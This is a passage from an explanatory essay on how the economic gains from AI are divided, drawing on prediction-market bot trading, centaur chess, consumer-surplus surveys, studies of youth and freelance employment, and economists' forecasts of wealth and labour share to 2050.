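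Joshua Della Vedova, the business professor who devised the definition, found that ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than the successful bots did, but bought late and at bad prices. Suppose a trader buys 100 contracts at 85 cents each and is right about 80 of them. She spends $85 and gets $80 back. A bot that buys 100 contracts early at 60 cents each and is right about only 70 spends $60 and gets $70 back.

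A definition based on the number of trades may count some very busy people as bots. The data company Bitquery instead looked for accounts that trade in every hour of the day. Its *How much of Polymarket is bots?* found that about one account in 200 does this, and that these accounts place more than six in ten trades.

In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) found that the top 1 per cent of profitable users took 76.5 per cent of all profits. Winners tended to post an offer and wait for someone to accept it, while losers accepted existing offers. But a slow trader who copies the winners by posting offers is in the same position as the London market maker, because when news breaks, a bot can accept her old price before she has read it.

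Most users don't risk much. The typical user made 46 trades over six weeks in May and June 2026, averaging $6.50 each, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). Still, more than 100,000 accounts in the Bloomberg analysis lost at least $1,000, almost twice as many as gained that much.

Automated trading may benefit people who never bet. If a contract that pays $1 when a candidate wins costs 45 cents and the opposite contract costs 50, a bot can buy both for 95 cents and be sure of getting $1. Such bots made $40 million on Polymarket in a year, according to DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to ‘bot-like’ bettors*, and their purchases push the combined price back towards $1. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied a rival exchange, Kalshi, in the month before the 2024 American election. Traders who made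 more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79 per cent of the volume and earned the highest returns, while people who traded just once had the lowest. The paper doesn't establish how many of the busy traders were bots. Kalshi's prices were more accurate than every poll-based forecast of the presidential race, though a poll-based model did better on contests for the House of Representatives, where little money was at stake. Anyone could look up Kalshi's prices for free, partly at the expense of the people who lost money betting.

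### Chess teams of people and computers

In chess, people tried to keep up with machines by working with them. Top players competed with computer help in León, Spain, between 1998 and 2002, and *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* includes these events in its data. For a time, such teams could beat computers playing alone. The economist Tyler Cowen recalls in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) that the person contributed mostly by deciding which program to trust when two disagreed, rather than by finding better moves.

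The best programs were stronger than the best people by about 2005, but people kept finding ways to help for years. The clearest evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move and may use any program. In a LessWrong forum discussion, *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player describes running several programs at once and comparing their suggestions. He says others search books of opening moves for a mistake and steer their opponents into it. *Talking modern correspondence chess*, published by the chess software company ChessBase, also says that people contribute by researching openings with a program. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, one player describes finding a new twelfth move against the reigning Russian correspondence champion. People and programs had overlooked the move because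 it seemed to lose a piece, until he thought of it and a computer confirmed that it worked.

By the early 2020s there was little sign that people could still improve on chess programs. In the world correspondence championship that began in 2022, the first 126 games to finish were all draws. If some players still added something useful to their programs, they should occasionally have won. But perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, so the programs may have become too good for anyone to improve on. Cowen reported in 2024 that choosing between programs was useful again because the leading ones worked on quite different principles, but another program made the choice.

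Most of this evidence is testimony from players, and some comes from a company with software to sell, so we can't use it to date the change precisely. But the order of events fits the break-even rule for checking an AI's answers. As the programs improved, people moved from choosing moves to choosing programs and studying openings, and they kept each of these jobs only while they were better at it than the programs.

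People still earn money from chess in competitions that ban computer help during play. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million, although a free program on a phone would have beaten either player. The audience wants to watch two people struggle. Some economists hope this preference for human work will support wages, and in chess it has persisted despite a very large gap in ability. But only the few players who win are paid well. Ordinary players have gained free analysis that is better than any world champion could have given them.

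### Conditions for keeping a gain

Slower parties did well when they could use what faster ones produced without competing against them. Index-fund holders, readers of election odds and amateurs who study with chess programs were in this position. Slower market makers, Polymarket bettors and correspondence players had to compete directly and were at a disadvantage against faster or stronger rivals. The toy-maker is in both positions, because she can gain from the retailer's agents as a shopper and still lose to them as a seller.

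Competition among fast traders helped investors when the traders competed on price. Market makers that undercut one another narrow the spread, and investors keep the difference. When firms compete on speed, they spend money on microwave links and sites next to the exchange, and investors get none of it back. The owner of a £10.00 offer would lose 2p whether six firms or sixty raced for it. Similarly, several retailers with fast agents would help the toy-maker if they undercut one another on groceries, but not if they raced to buy up the timber she needs.

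Rules helped as long as somebody enforced them against the winners' wishes. As Aquilina and colleagues point out, firms that profit from speed races have a strong incentive to preserve the current market. Citadel, for example, went to court over a trading delay of a third of a millisecond.

That case also shows how different these markets are from the future the toy-maker worries about. Human lawyers argued it before human judges, seven months after the regulator's approval, and no trading software took part. Trading and chess programs are narrow, so they could replace a floor trader but couldn't do the other jobs he might apply for or lobby for a better rule. People owned the programs and collected the profits, which governments could tax. Fast traders also needed slower investors, whereas the retailer may not need the toy-maker at all. Without slower investors, there would be fewer outdated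 prices to exploit and less trade to earn a spread on.

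## Who has received the gains from deployed AI so far

For now, AI companies need the toy-maker. She is their customer, and most of their systems still need someone to tell them what to do and check the result. All the figures on who has gained from AI come from this period, so they can't show how the gains will be divided once AI works better without her.

### What users get

Most people pay nothing for a chatbot, so sales are a poor measure of what it is worth to them. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a sum of money. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. Someone who refuses $20 values a month of access at more than $20. The paper used 1,908 answers from March 2026 to estimate how many users would refuse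 any given amount, and from that the average value.

The smallest payment a person would accept to give up a product equals her consumer surplus, because she also saves the product's price. For the toy-maker's bookkeeping agent, that payment would be $460 a month.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Value to the median user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
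| American users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

According to Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, an online update to the study, the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, while the value per user fell slightly.

The average value that users place on their AI tools is eleven times the median, so a minority of users receives most of the surplus. Half of all users value the tools at less than $11.48 a month, and this half, which is not mainly the poor or the less educated, gets under 5 per cent of the total. Regular use has the largest effect on how much people value AI, adding about $37 a month to the median. Income has little effect once the study allows for how people use AI, and a college degree has no clear effect.

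The estimate depends a good deal on a few users who value AI highly. On a curve that matches the published average and median, nearly half of the average comes from value between $200 and $500 a month. The true figure could be higher, because 12 per cent of people refused even $500 and the study counts nothing above that amount. It could also be lower, because nobody had to go through with the trade and the participants came from an online survey panel. A quarter of them had a paid subscription, including those paid for by employers, whereas Frazier's figure for American households was under 3 per cent. The economists took the number of users from a separate survey, which corrects for how many people use AI but not for how much this group values it.

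The survey can also overstate how much users gain as a group, because it asks each person to give up AI while everyone else keeps it. If the toy-maker went without her agents for a month while rival shops kept theirs, she might want $300 to make up for lost customers. If every shop gave up its agents at once, $100 might be enough. The other $200 compensates her for falling behind her rivals, but the survey counts it as a gain from AI.

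Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with $14.2 billion of revenue and conclude that consumers capture most of the gains. An earlier comparison by two of them, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put the 2024 surplus at $97 billion and American revenue at about $7 billion. The newer ratio is about twelve to one, but it overstates consumers' share. The $14.2 billion is a July 2025 forecast of worldwide consumer spending that year, and it leaves out what businesses pay. In August 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue alone was running at more than $65 billion a year, including sales to businesses around the world. A fair comparison would also have to count what those businesses gain. Consumers very likely do get much more value from chatbots than they pay for, but the ratio doesn't show how all the gains from AI are divided.

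### Why inventors usually keep little

Past innovations give some reason to expect buyers of AI to do well. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Buyers got most of the rest through lower prices.

Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep about 7 per cent of the saving from an innovation in the first year. If an inventor finds a way to make a $100 toy for $60, she would charge $62.80 and buyers would save $37.20. Her share then shrinks by about 20 per cent a year as rivals copy the method, patents run out and better methods appear. It falls to 2.6 per cent after five years and under 1 per cent after ten.

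Nordhaus got the 7 per cent from how profit margins in American business moved with productivity. He couldn't estimate the rate of shrinkage from the same data, so he took it from research on how long firms keep renewing their patents. Other assumptions give an overall share of 1.3 to 3.3 per cent. This share is also an average across industries that differ widely. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of the paper, gives medicines as a case where strong patents may let producers keep a large part of the value.

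He used the result to explain the technology bubble of the late 1990s. Shares in new technology companies had risen by nearly $6 trillion, which would have made sense if the companies could keep 90 per cent of the value they created. If they could keep only 7 per cent, the rise should have been about $410 billion. He thought even 7 per cent might be too high, because new firms could enter easily and information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. Twenty years earlier, a rival to the Encyclopaedia Britannica would have needed many scholars and a printing operation, but by 2004 people could read encyclopedias online for free.

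AI models are also information, but a company can keep its model on its own servers and sell only the answers. A rival can imitate those answers through distillation, but it can't copy the model file. Few companies have the chips, electricity and money needed to compete at the frontier. Marciniak adds that a firm with both a model and a cloud platform can reserve scarce processors for itself and build the model into software its customers already use. Each of these advantages could raise the share of the gains that AI companies keep, or slow its decline.

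Even if AI companies keep as small a share of the gains as past innovators did, owners of capital such as data centres and robots could still take most of the income. Nordhaus's estimate of the innovators' share counted only profits above the normal return on investment. In Trammell and Patel's scenario, the owners of machines receive nearly all income as the normal return on an enormous stock of capital.

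### Young workers

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records of millions of American workers. It finds no widespread job losses from AI up to June 2026. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

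For every 100 young people in the more exposed occupations in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, there were 89 in June 2026. In less exposed occupations the number rose from 100 to 110, and 89 is 19 per cent less than 110. Roughly half of this gap is growth that the more exposed occupations missed, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of their jobs disappeared.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Employment of young people fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly helps people with their work, employment is flat or rising, especially among the experienced. The three economists think the type of knowledge matters. Young workers rely on what they learned from textbooks and written procedures, which AI has also learned, while experienced workers know things that few people write down. If the toy-maker had staff,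 AI could probably replace a trainee bookkeeper sooner than a carver who can feel when a piece of wood is about to split.

That helps the carver only while AI lacks her kind of knowledge. It may also hurt future carvers, because people learn this knowledge on the job. If fewer firms hire beginners, fewer people will gain the experience that still protects older workers.

Base pay has hardly changed so far, so the loss falls on young people who don't get one of these jobs. A firm that uses cheaper AI instead of a junior employee keeps the saving as profit unless competitors save as much and cut their prices, in which case customers get it.

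### AI or remote work?

The payroll figures show a pattern, but they don't prove that AI caused it. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work may be the main reason firms hire fewer beginners. Beginners who work from home are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, so an experienced person becomes the better hire.

The two explanations are difficult to separate because they apply mostly to the same jobs. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both AI exposure and remote work, while electricians and cleaners rank near the bottom for both. If a study measures only AI exposure, its estimate of AI's effect will therefore include some of the effect of remote work.

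Lambert and Schindler studied records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they examined AI and remote work separately, each seemed to explain a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of hires that went to beginners in jobs with high exposure, relative to jobs with low exposure. When they examined both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they couldn't distinguish from zero. By 2025, about one in 20 new hires of financial analysts had shifted from a junior to a senior person, relative to hires of construction carpenters, who can't work from home. Firms and regions that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired fewer beginners.

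The timing also counts against AI as the original cause, because the junior share of hiring in four countries began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Allwork.Space's *Remote Work May Be To Blame For Gen Z’s Entry-Level Hiring Crisis* (2026) cites New York Fed research that links jobs people can do remotely to as much as 64 per cent of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic.

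In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a post that accompanied the August revision, the Stanford team replied that the gap remains when they control for remote work, rising interest rates and the technology sector. They also note that it kept widening until mid-2026. Remote work alone doesn't easily explain that, since the big shift to working from home came in 2020. But they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it began before AI was in wide use, and that it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

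Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. Lambert and Schindler look at how firms divide their hires between beginners and experienced people. If AI led firms to cut both kinds of hiring by the same proportion, the beginners' share would not change, but young people would still have fewer jobs. Their data stop in 2025, before the newest agents, and they say they have not ruled out strong effects of AI on work. Forked Lightning combines the two causes, arguing that remote work broke junior office jobs into routine, machine-readable tasks that were easier to hand over to AI.

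### What Europe's figures add

In Germany, full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations fell by 14 per cent after the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment in those occupations rose by 1.8 per cent, while in the least exposed occupations it fell by 6.4 per cent. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports these figures from a new indicator by the ifo Institute, an economic research body in Munich. In ifo's announcement, *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026), its president said he saw no broad job losses from AI so far, but that people starting their careers feel the change first. Smaller age groups and longer training could also explain part of the fall among young workers.

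Ketheeswaran (2026), in *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?*, reports no general fall in German employment due to AI, but a small and growing negative effect on younger people.

The European Union shows less sign of a problem specific to young workers. The EU agency Eurofound sorted occupations by how much people actually use AI in them, rather than how much they could. Among newly hired people aged 15 to 29, the share who went into jobs with heavy AI use rose from 27.7 per cent in 2019 to 30.3 per cent in 2025. Young people's hiring rate fell from 17.9 to 15.9 per cent after 2022, but the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell slightly more in proportion, from 10.2 to 8.9 per cent. The 15 to 29 group may still hide a decline among beginners, because it includes people with years of experience, while the American and German declines concern people in their early twenties.

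Lambert and Schindler cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that linked surveys of AI use at work to official earnings records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT. They also cite work by Azar and others that found starting pay for junior jobs fell by 6.3 per cent at exposed firms, which conflicts with the finding that pay has not moved. Several groups have found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. The decline in hiring seems real in some countries, but nobody has yet shown how much of it AI caused.

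### Freelancers

Freelancers are closer to the toy-maker's position, since each is a one-person business. A study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, described by Marciniak, found that freelancers in the most exposed occupations got less work and earned less after ChatGPT and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out. A strong record did not protect them, and some of the best freelancers may have lost disproportionately.

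The freelancers' clients could use the same AI tools that helped individuals do better work in the experiments, so freelancers could lose jobs even if AI improved their own work. Suppose the toy-maker used to pay an illustrator $300 for the pictures in her catalogue, and now makes them herself with an AI tool for $5. She gains $295 if she likes the new pictures as much, and the illustrator loses a $300 job. The illustrator can use AI too, and might finish the pictures in an hour instead of a day, but that doesn't help if nobody orders them.

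The harm to top freelancers also fits the writing experiment, in which ChatGPT narrowed the gap between good and bad writers. Individuals therefore gain most from AI when they buy skills they lack, and those selling a skill that AI makes available to everyone are most at risk.

So a rise in the number of one-person companies would not by itself support the empowerment claim. Some founders would be people like the toy-maker, who couldn't have opened a shop without AI. Others might be graduates who couldn't find a first job, or former employees who now do the same work for less. To tell these groups apart, we would need to know what the owners earn and what they would have earned otherwise.

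### Large firms and small ones

Babina and colleagues found that American firms that invested more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, and brought out more new products. But the gains went mostly to larger firms, and industries with more AI investment became more concentrated, as Marciniak reports. Small firms should instead be catching up if individuals and small businesses gain more from AI than large organisations, as Karpathy argued of the early chatbots. The study appeared in 2024, so it mostly covers firms that had to build their own AI. A small firm that can rent an agent for $40 a month may do better.

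Large firms have adopted agents quickly since then, but it is less clear whether they have profited. In McKinsey's survey of August 2026, 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Firms may have passed the savings on to customers, spent them on the AI itself, or saved nothing.

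Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in September. Besides writing code, someone still has to decide what to build, test it and get it approved. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else stayed the same, the formula for human steps implies that coding had been about 36 per cent of the work. The other 64 per cent would then limit the gains from any further improvement in coding.

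Downloads did not rise as much as releases either. Users have limited time for new software, so extra products partly compete for the same people. The toy-maker would face a similar limit if AI let every toy shop bring out 30 per cent more designs while parents spent the same amount on toys. Parents would have more choice, but the average shop would sell no more.

These results suggest that people's work and attention still limit how much firms gain from AI. They don't show what a firm would gain once agents could also choose, test and approve its products. A large firm might then benefit more than a small one because it can afford to run more agents, or competition might still force firms to pass the benefit on to customers.

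### Prices and open models

Basic AI is already cheap. At Meta's lowest price of 20 cents per million tokens, the toy-maker could have an agent write several long novels' worth of text for less than a dollar. Marciniak lists falling running costs, smaller models, open-weight releases and rented cloud capacity among the things that help newcomers compete.

Lower prices let everyone buy more without changing anyone's share. If the price of tokens falls by 90 per cent, the toy-maker can run ten agents for what one used to cost, and a retailer that ran a million can run ten million. She may be much better off, but she still has one agent for every million the retailer runs.

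Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which a consumer can download and keep, trail the best closed models by about four months. That is a short wait for her. If each new generation of models is worth an extra $10 a month to her, getting it four months late costs her $40.

The shop owner could lose much more as a competitor. Suppose she and the retailer are both looking for the next popular toy, and whoever finds it first gets most of the orders. In May she gets the model the retailer used in January, but by then the retailer has a better one. She is always four months behind, even though her model keeps improving and would have beaten anything the retailer had a year ago. A four-month lead would also help a criminal looking for security flaws in her shop's software.

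The short lag before open models catch up hurts individuals as competitors, but it also protects them as buyers. A company can charge a high price for a new ability only until an open model offers something similar. Nordhaus estimates that an innovator's share of the gains takes about three and a half years to fall by half, so a four-month lead leaves very little time to profit. But a company that always has a new lead can keep charging customers who would lose money by falling behind, such as trading firms or rival retailers. Consumers who can wait would get most of the value of AI, while businesses that can't wait would pass part of their gains to the AI companies.

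### Abilities that most people can't buy

The four-month estimate compares models that outsiders can use and measure. Some of the most capable systems are not for sale to everyone, or not yet. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected users. Axios reported that the version of GPT-6 Astra OpenAI released in September 2026 refuses advanced hacking requests, and that OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

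AI companies can also use a model before anyone else can. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not released. Mathematicians can read the papers but can't use the model on their own problems. If a company used a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models took another four months to match it, people who rely on open models would be seven months behind the company.

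AI differs most from the innovations Nordhaus studied in that a company can profit from it without selling it or its products. Someone who invented a better loom usually had to sell looms or cloth to make money from it, and buyers benefited either way. An AI company can use its best model to design the next one, or to find investments, without offering it to customers. People might still benefit from what the model produces, but they would have no access to the model itself, and competition between sellers would not lower its price.

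The companies have a reason to restrict hacking tools. If everyone got a new model's full abilities on the same day, attackers could use them before most defenders had fixed their software. Giving selected defenders a head start may make the toy-maker safer than equal access would. But she could not check her own shop with the strongest tools, and her safety would depend on whether the company that makes her shop software was among those selected.

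## What economists, AI experts and the public expect

No data can yet show who gains once AI works better without a human involved, but researchers have asked several groups to forecast it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (about half from AI companies and half from policy institutes), 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and participants took eight hours on average to complete it. Only about 3 per cent of the 4,866 experts contacted did so, and two of the 69 economists came from the pool of famous ones, such as Nobel laureates.

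Respondents made overall forecasts of the American economy in 2030 and 2050, and separate forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, AI and robots outperform people at most mental and physical tasks, and do them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance on average.

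### Forecasts of wealth, work and pay

One question asked for "the fraction of the national wealth owned by the top 10% wealthiest individuals". ("Individuals" was a slip, since the explanation below the question spoke of households.) Another asked for the labour force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. These are the median forecasts for 2050:

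| Group | Richest tenth's share of wealth | The same, with rapid AI | Participation rate | The same, with rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 75% | 80% | 58.3% | 55% |
| AI experts | 75% | 80% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 74.5% | 75% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 75% | 80% | 60% | 57.7% |
| *Recent figure* | *71.2% (2023)* | | *62.6% (2025)* | |

Respondents also forecast labor's share of income in the U.S. nonfarm business sector for 2030 and 2050. The median economist expected it to fall from 55.5 per cent in 2025 to 50 per cent in 2050, or to 45 per cent with rapid AI. AI experts expected 40 per cent with rapid AI. But economists expected the median household's yearly income, after inflation, to rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $93,175 in 2050, or to $100,000 with rapid AI. So the typical economist thinks that ordinary households will become better off while workers' share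 of income shrinks, and that faster AI will strengthen both trends.

A labour share of 45 per cent is far above the near-zero share in some of the models, although the rapid scenario comes close to the kind of AI those models assume. Trammell, who co-wrote the survey, expects capital to receive nearly all income after full automation. When economists explained why growth would stay modest, they mostly gave reasons for delay, such as the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and AI's need for power plants, chips and data centres. Their forecasts therefore don't contradict models of a later, fully automated economy.

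The median forecasts are very uncertain. Economists' forecasts of the richest tenth's share in 2050 have a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, more than the gap between the overall forecast and the one for rapid AI. They see roughly a one-in-seven chance that, with rapid AI, labour force participation will be below 45 per cent in 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce. The survey collected only best guesses for the labour share.

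### Who would get the extra output

The table below combines the forecasts to estimate roughly how the growth would be divided. It assumes that the labour share in business applies to the whole economy, and that growth changes steadily between the two forecast periods.

| Forecast for 2050 | Growth in output | Growth in total pay | Growth in all other income | Growth in median household income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
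| Economists, overall | 85% | 67% | 108% | 16% |
| Economists, rapid AI | 131% | 87% | 185% | 24% |
| AI experts, rapid AI | 200% | 117% | 305% | 18% |

If AI advances rapidly, economists expect the economy to be about a quarter larger than in their overall forecast, but the median household's income to be only 7 per cent higher. If total wealth grows in line with output, the poorest 90 per cent of households would own almost exactly the same amount in both cases, and the richest 10 per cent would get nearly all of the extra wealth.

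These medians come from separate questions, and perhaps no single economist believes the whole combination. It is odd, for example, that total pay would rise by 87 per cent and the median household's income by only 24 per cent. A growing population explains part of the difference, and the best-paid workers might take much of the rest. But respondents may also have extended the line on the chart of past data beside each question. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasters may have relied too heavily on those charts.

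### Disagreement about AI or about its effects

Karger and colleagues tested a claim by another researcher, Cunningham, that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. They divided the variation in economists' forecasts by source. For the richest tenth's share of wealth in 2050, 79 per cent came from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen at a given level of AI progress, and 19 per cent came from disagreement among economists about the same question. Disagreement about how fast AI will progress accounted for only 0.1 per cent.

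Economists' forecasts of wealth concentration depend little on how fast AI advances. The median economist expects the richest tenth to own 80 per cent of wealth with rapid AI, which implies about 74 per cent otherwise. A quarter of economists gave rapid AI a chance of 20 per cent or more, and another quarter gave it less than 7 per cent. Because the two outcomes differ by only 6 points, raising the chance of rapid AI from 7 to 20 per cent raises the forecast by less than one point. That chance would matter far more to someone who expects rapid AI to push labour's share of income close to zero.

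The scenarios also end in 2030, so two economists who both assume rapid progress until then may still have very different ideas of what AI can do in 2045. The method counts that as a disagreement about economics. The paper mentions a related problem, that people could picture different abilities under the same label, but says this probably had little effect.

AI experts and economists also differed mostly on the consequences of rapid AI. The middle half of each group put the chance of rapid AI at roughly 5 to 20 per cent, so the AI experts were no more confident that it would arrive. If it did, AI experts expected growth of 5.3 per cent a year in the late 2040s, compared with the economists' 3.5 per cent, and unemployment of 8 per cent, compared with 6 per cent. They also expected a lower labour share and a lower median income than economists did, despite the faster growth.

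The public put the chance of rapid AI slightly higher, at 18 per cent, and its wealth forecasts for 2050 matched the economists'. The two groups differed much more over policy. Among the public, 57 per cent supported a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one, compared with 14 per cent of economists. For a basic income of $1,000 a month, the size of Nayebi's benchmark, support was 48 per cent among the public and 37 per cent among economists. Most economists preferred retraining. But the survey did not tell people to assume rapid AI when it asked which policies they supported, so economists who rejected a basic income might want one if retraining no longer led to a job.

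### How the question changes the answer

Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* describes a May poll in which about 40 prominent American economists took part. According to Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026), 9 per cent agreed that AI would cause "a substantial increase in the unemployment rates in advanced countries" within ten years, 25 per cent disagreed and almost two thirds were uncertain, with answers weighted by each economist's confidence. 51 per cent agreed that AI would reduce what "substantial numbers of high-skilled workers" can earn, and 13 per cent disagreed.

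Economists can therefore seem relaxed or worried depending on the measure. In comments to the Clark Center, Erik Hurst wrote that technologies that displace workers have historically reduced labour force participation rather than raised unemployment, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study seem to agree. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect unemployment of only 6 per cent in 2050, but they also expect AI to have reduced the workforce by about 10 million people. Hilary Hoynes was more confident that inequality would rise than that unemployment would.

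An earlier Clark Center poll asked whether AI was likely to have "a measurable impact in increasing income inequality". Two of the best-known experts on automation, both at MIT, gave opposite answers. Daron Acemoglu thought that less educated, lower-paid workers would bear most of the burden. David Autor thought AI was slightly more likely to reduce inequality, and expected highly skilled workers to lose ground relative to others rather than become poorer. That would benefit people without a degree who can now do work that used to require one. But both economists were talking about differences in pay between workers, and either could be right about those and still miss a shift of income from workers to owners.

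### What workers expect for themselves

Members of the public in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast the whole economy, whereas opinion polls usually ask people about their own prospects. Two thirds of American workers expect AI to make working life worse by eliminating jobs and adding pressure, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026). As reported, the answer combines two complaints, so it doesn't show how many people fear losing their job. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,533 workers in June for the Groundwork Collaborative, which Semafor describes as a liberal group. The margin of error was 2.7 percentage points. According to Semafor, 40 per cent of those earning $100,000 or more expect AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19 per cent of those earning less than $50,000.

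Fortune (2026) reports that in another American poll, for the Milken Institute, 68 per cent of business leaders but only 27 per cent of workers expected to be better off in five years. Leaders may be more optimistic for reasons unrelated to AI, such as savings and a secure position. But Harris Poll (2026), which carried out the survey, also found that workers doubted the promised benefits of AI would ever reach them.

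Americans don't seem to doubt that AI will bring benefits. The share who expect it to help economic growth rose from 47 per cent in autumn 2025 to 59 per cent in summer 2026, according to JUST Capital (2026). From spring to summer 2026, the share of corporate leaders who expect large-scale job losses within two or three years rose from 13 to 22 per cent. Leaders know their own hiring plans, so this rise may be more informative than workers' fears.

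Few surveys cover influence. The American foreign policy institute CFR (2026) surveyed 350 experts, and one of their main fears was that AI laboratories would gain power over the governments meant to supervise them. Voters still have a say, and AI is already a bigger election issue for them than guns, climate change or abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*.

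### Gains across countries

The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey of economists, also questions a standing panel of AI experts. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the results from June and July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5 per cent in 2050, up from about 2 per cent a year in recent decades. Developing economies would grow by about 6 per cent, up from 4.4 per cent in 2025.

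Poorer countries would gain in absolute terms but catch up much more slowly. If developing economies grow by 4.4 per cent a year and rich ones by 2 per cent, the developing economies double in size relative to the rich ones in about 30 years. At 6 and 5 per cent, it takes about 73 years. Some panellists said that robots could bring factories back to rich countries and that workers in poor ones would lose their usual route into better jobs, much as Trammell and Patel argue.

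Some of the expected gains are in health rather than income. With rapid AI, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100, ten years more than with slow AI. Deaths from tuberculosis, AIDS and malaria would fall to 500,000 a year by 2050 instead of 1.65 million. Yet forecasters expect life satisfaction worldwide to stay almost flat, at about 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, partly because they doubt the new wealth will be widely shared.

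### How much weight the forecasts can bear

None of the forecasts of wealth or labour shares described here can be checked before 2030. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions with much shorter horizons, and nobody knows whether that skill extends to forecasts for 2050, 25 years ahead. Respondents saw an earlier panel's average answers before giving their own probabilities for the three scenarios, which may have made the groups' answers more similar.

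Expectations about AI progress may already be shifting. Karger and colleagues report that the institute's standing panel, questioned in February 2026, thought rapid AI progress was more likely than the study's own respondents had, but made almost the same economic forecasts.

On the economists' own numbers, if the chance of rapid AI were 50 per cent instead of 14, the richest tenth's expected share of wealth in 2050 would be only about 2 percentage points higher. If the economists are wrong about how rapid AI would affect the economy, that could matter far more, and they have no experience of such an economy. The charts beside their questions covered only decades in which firms still needed people to do most of the work.
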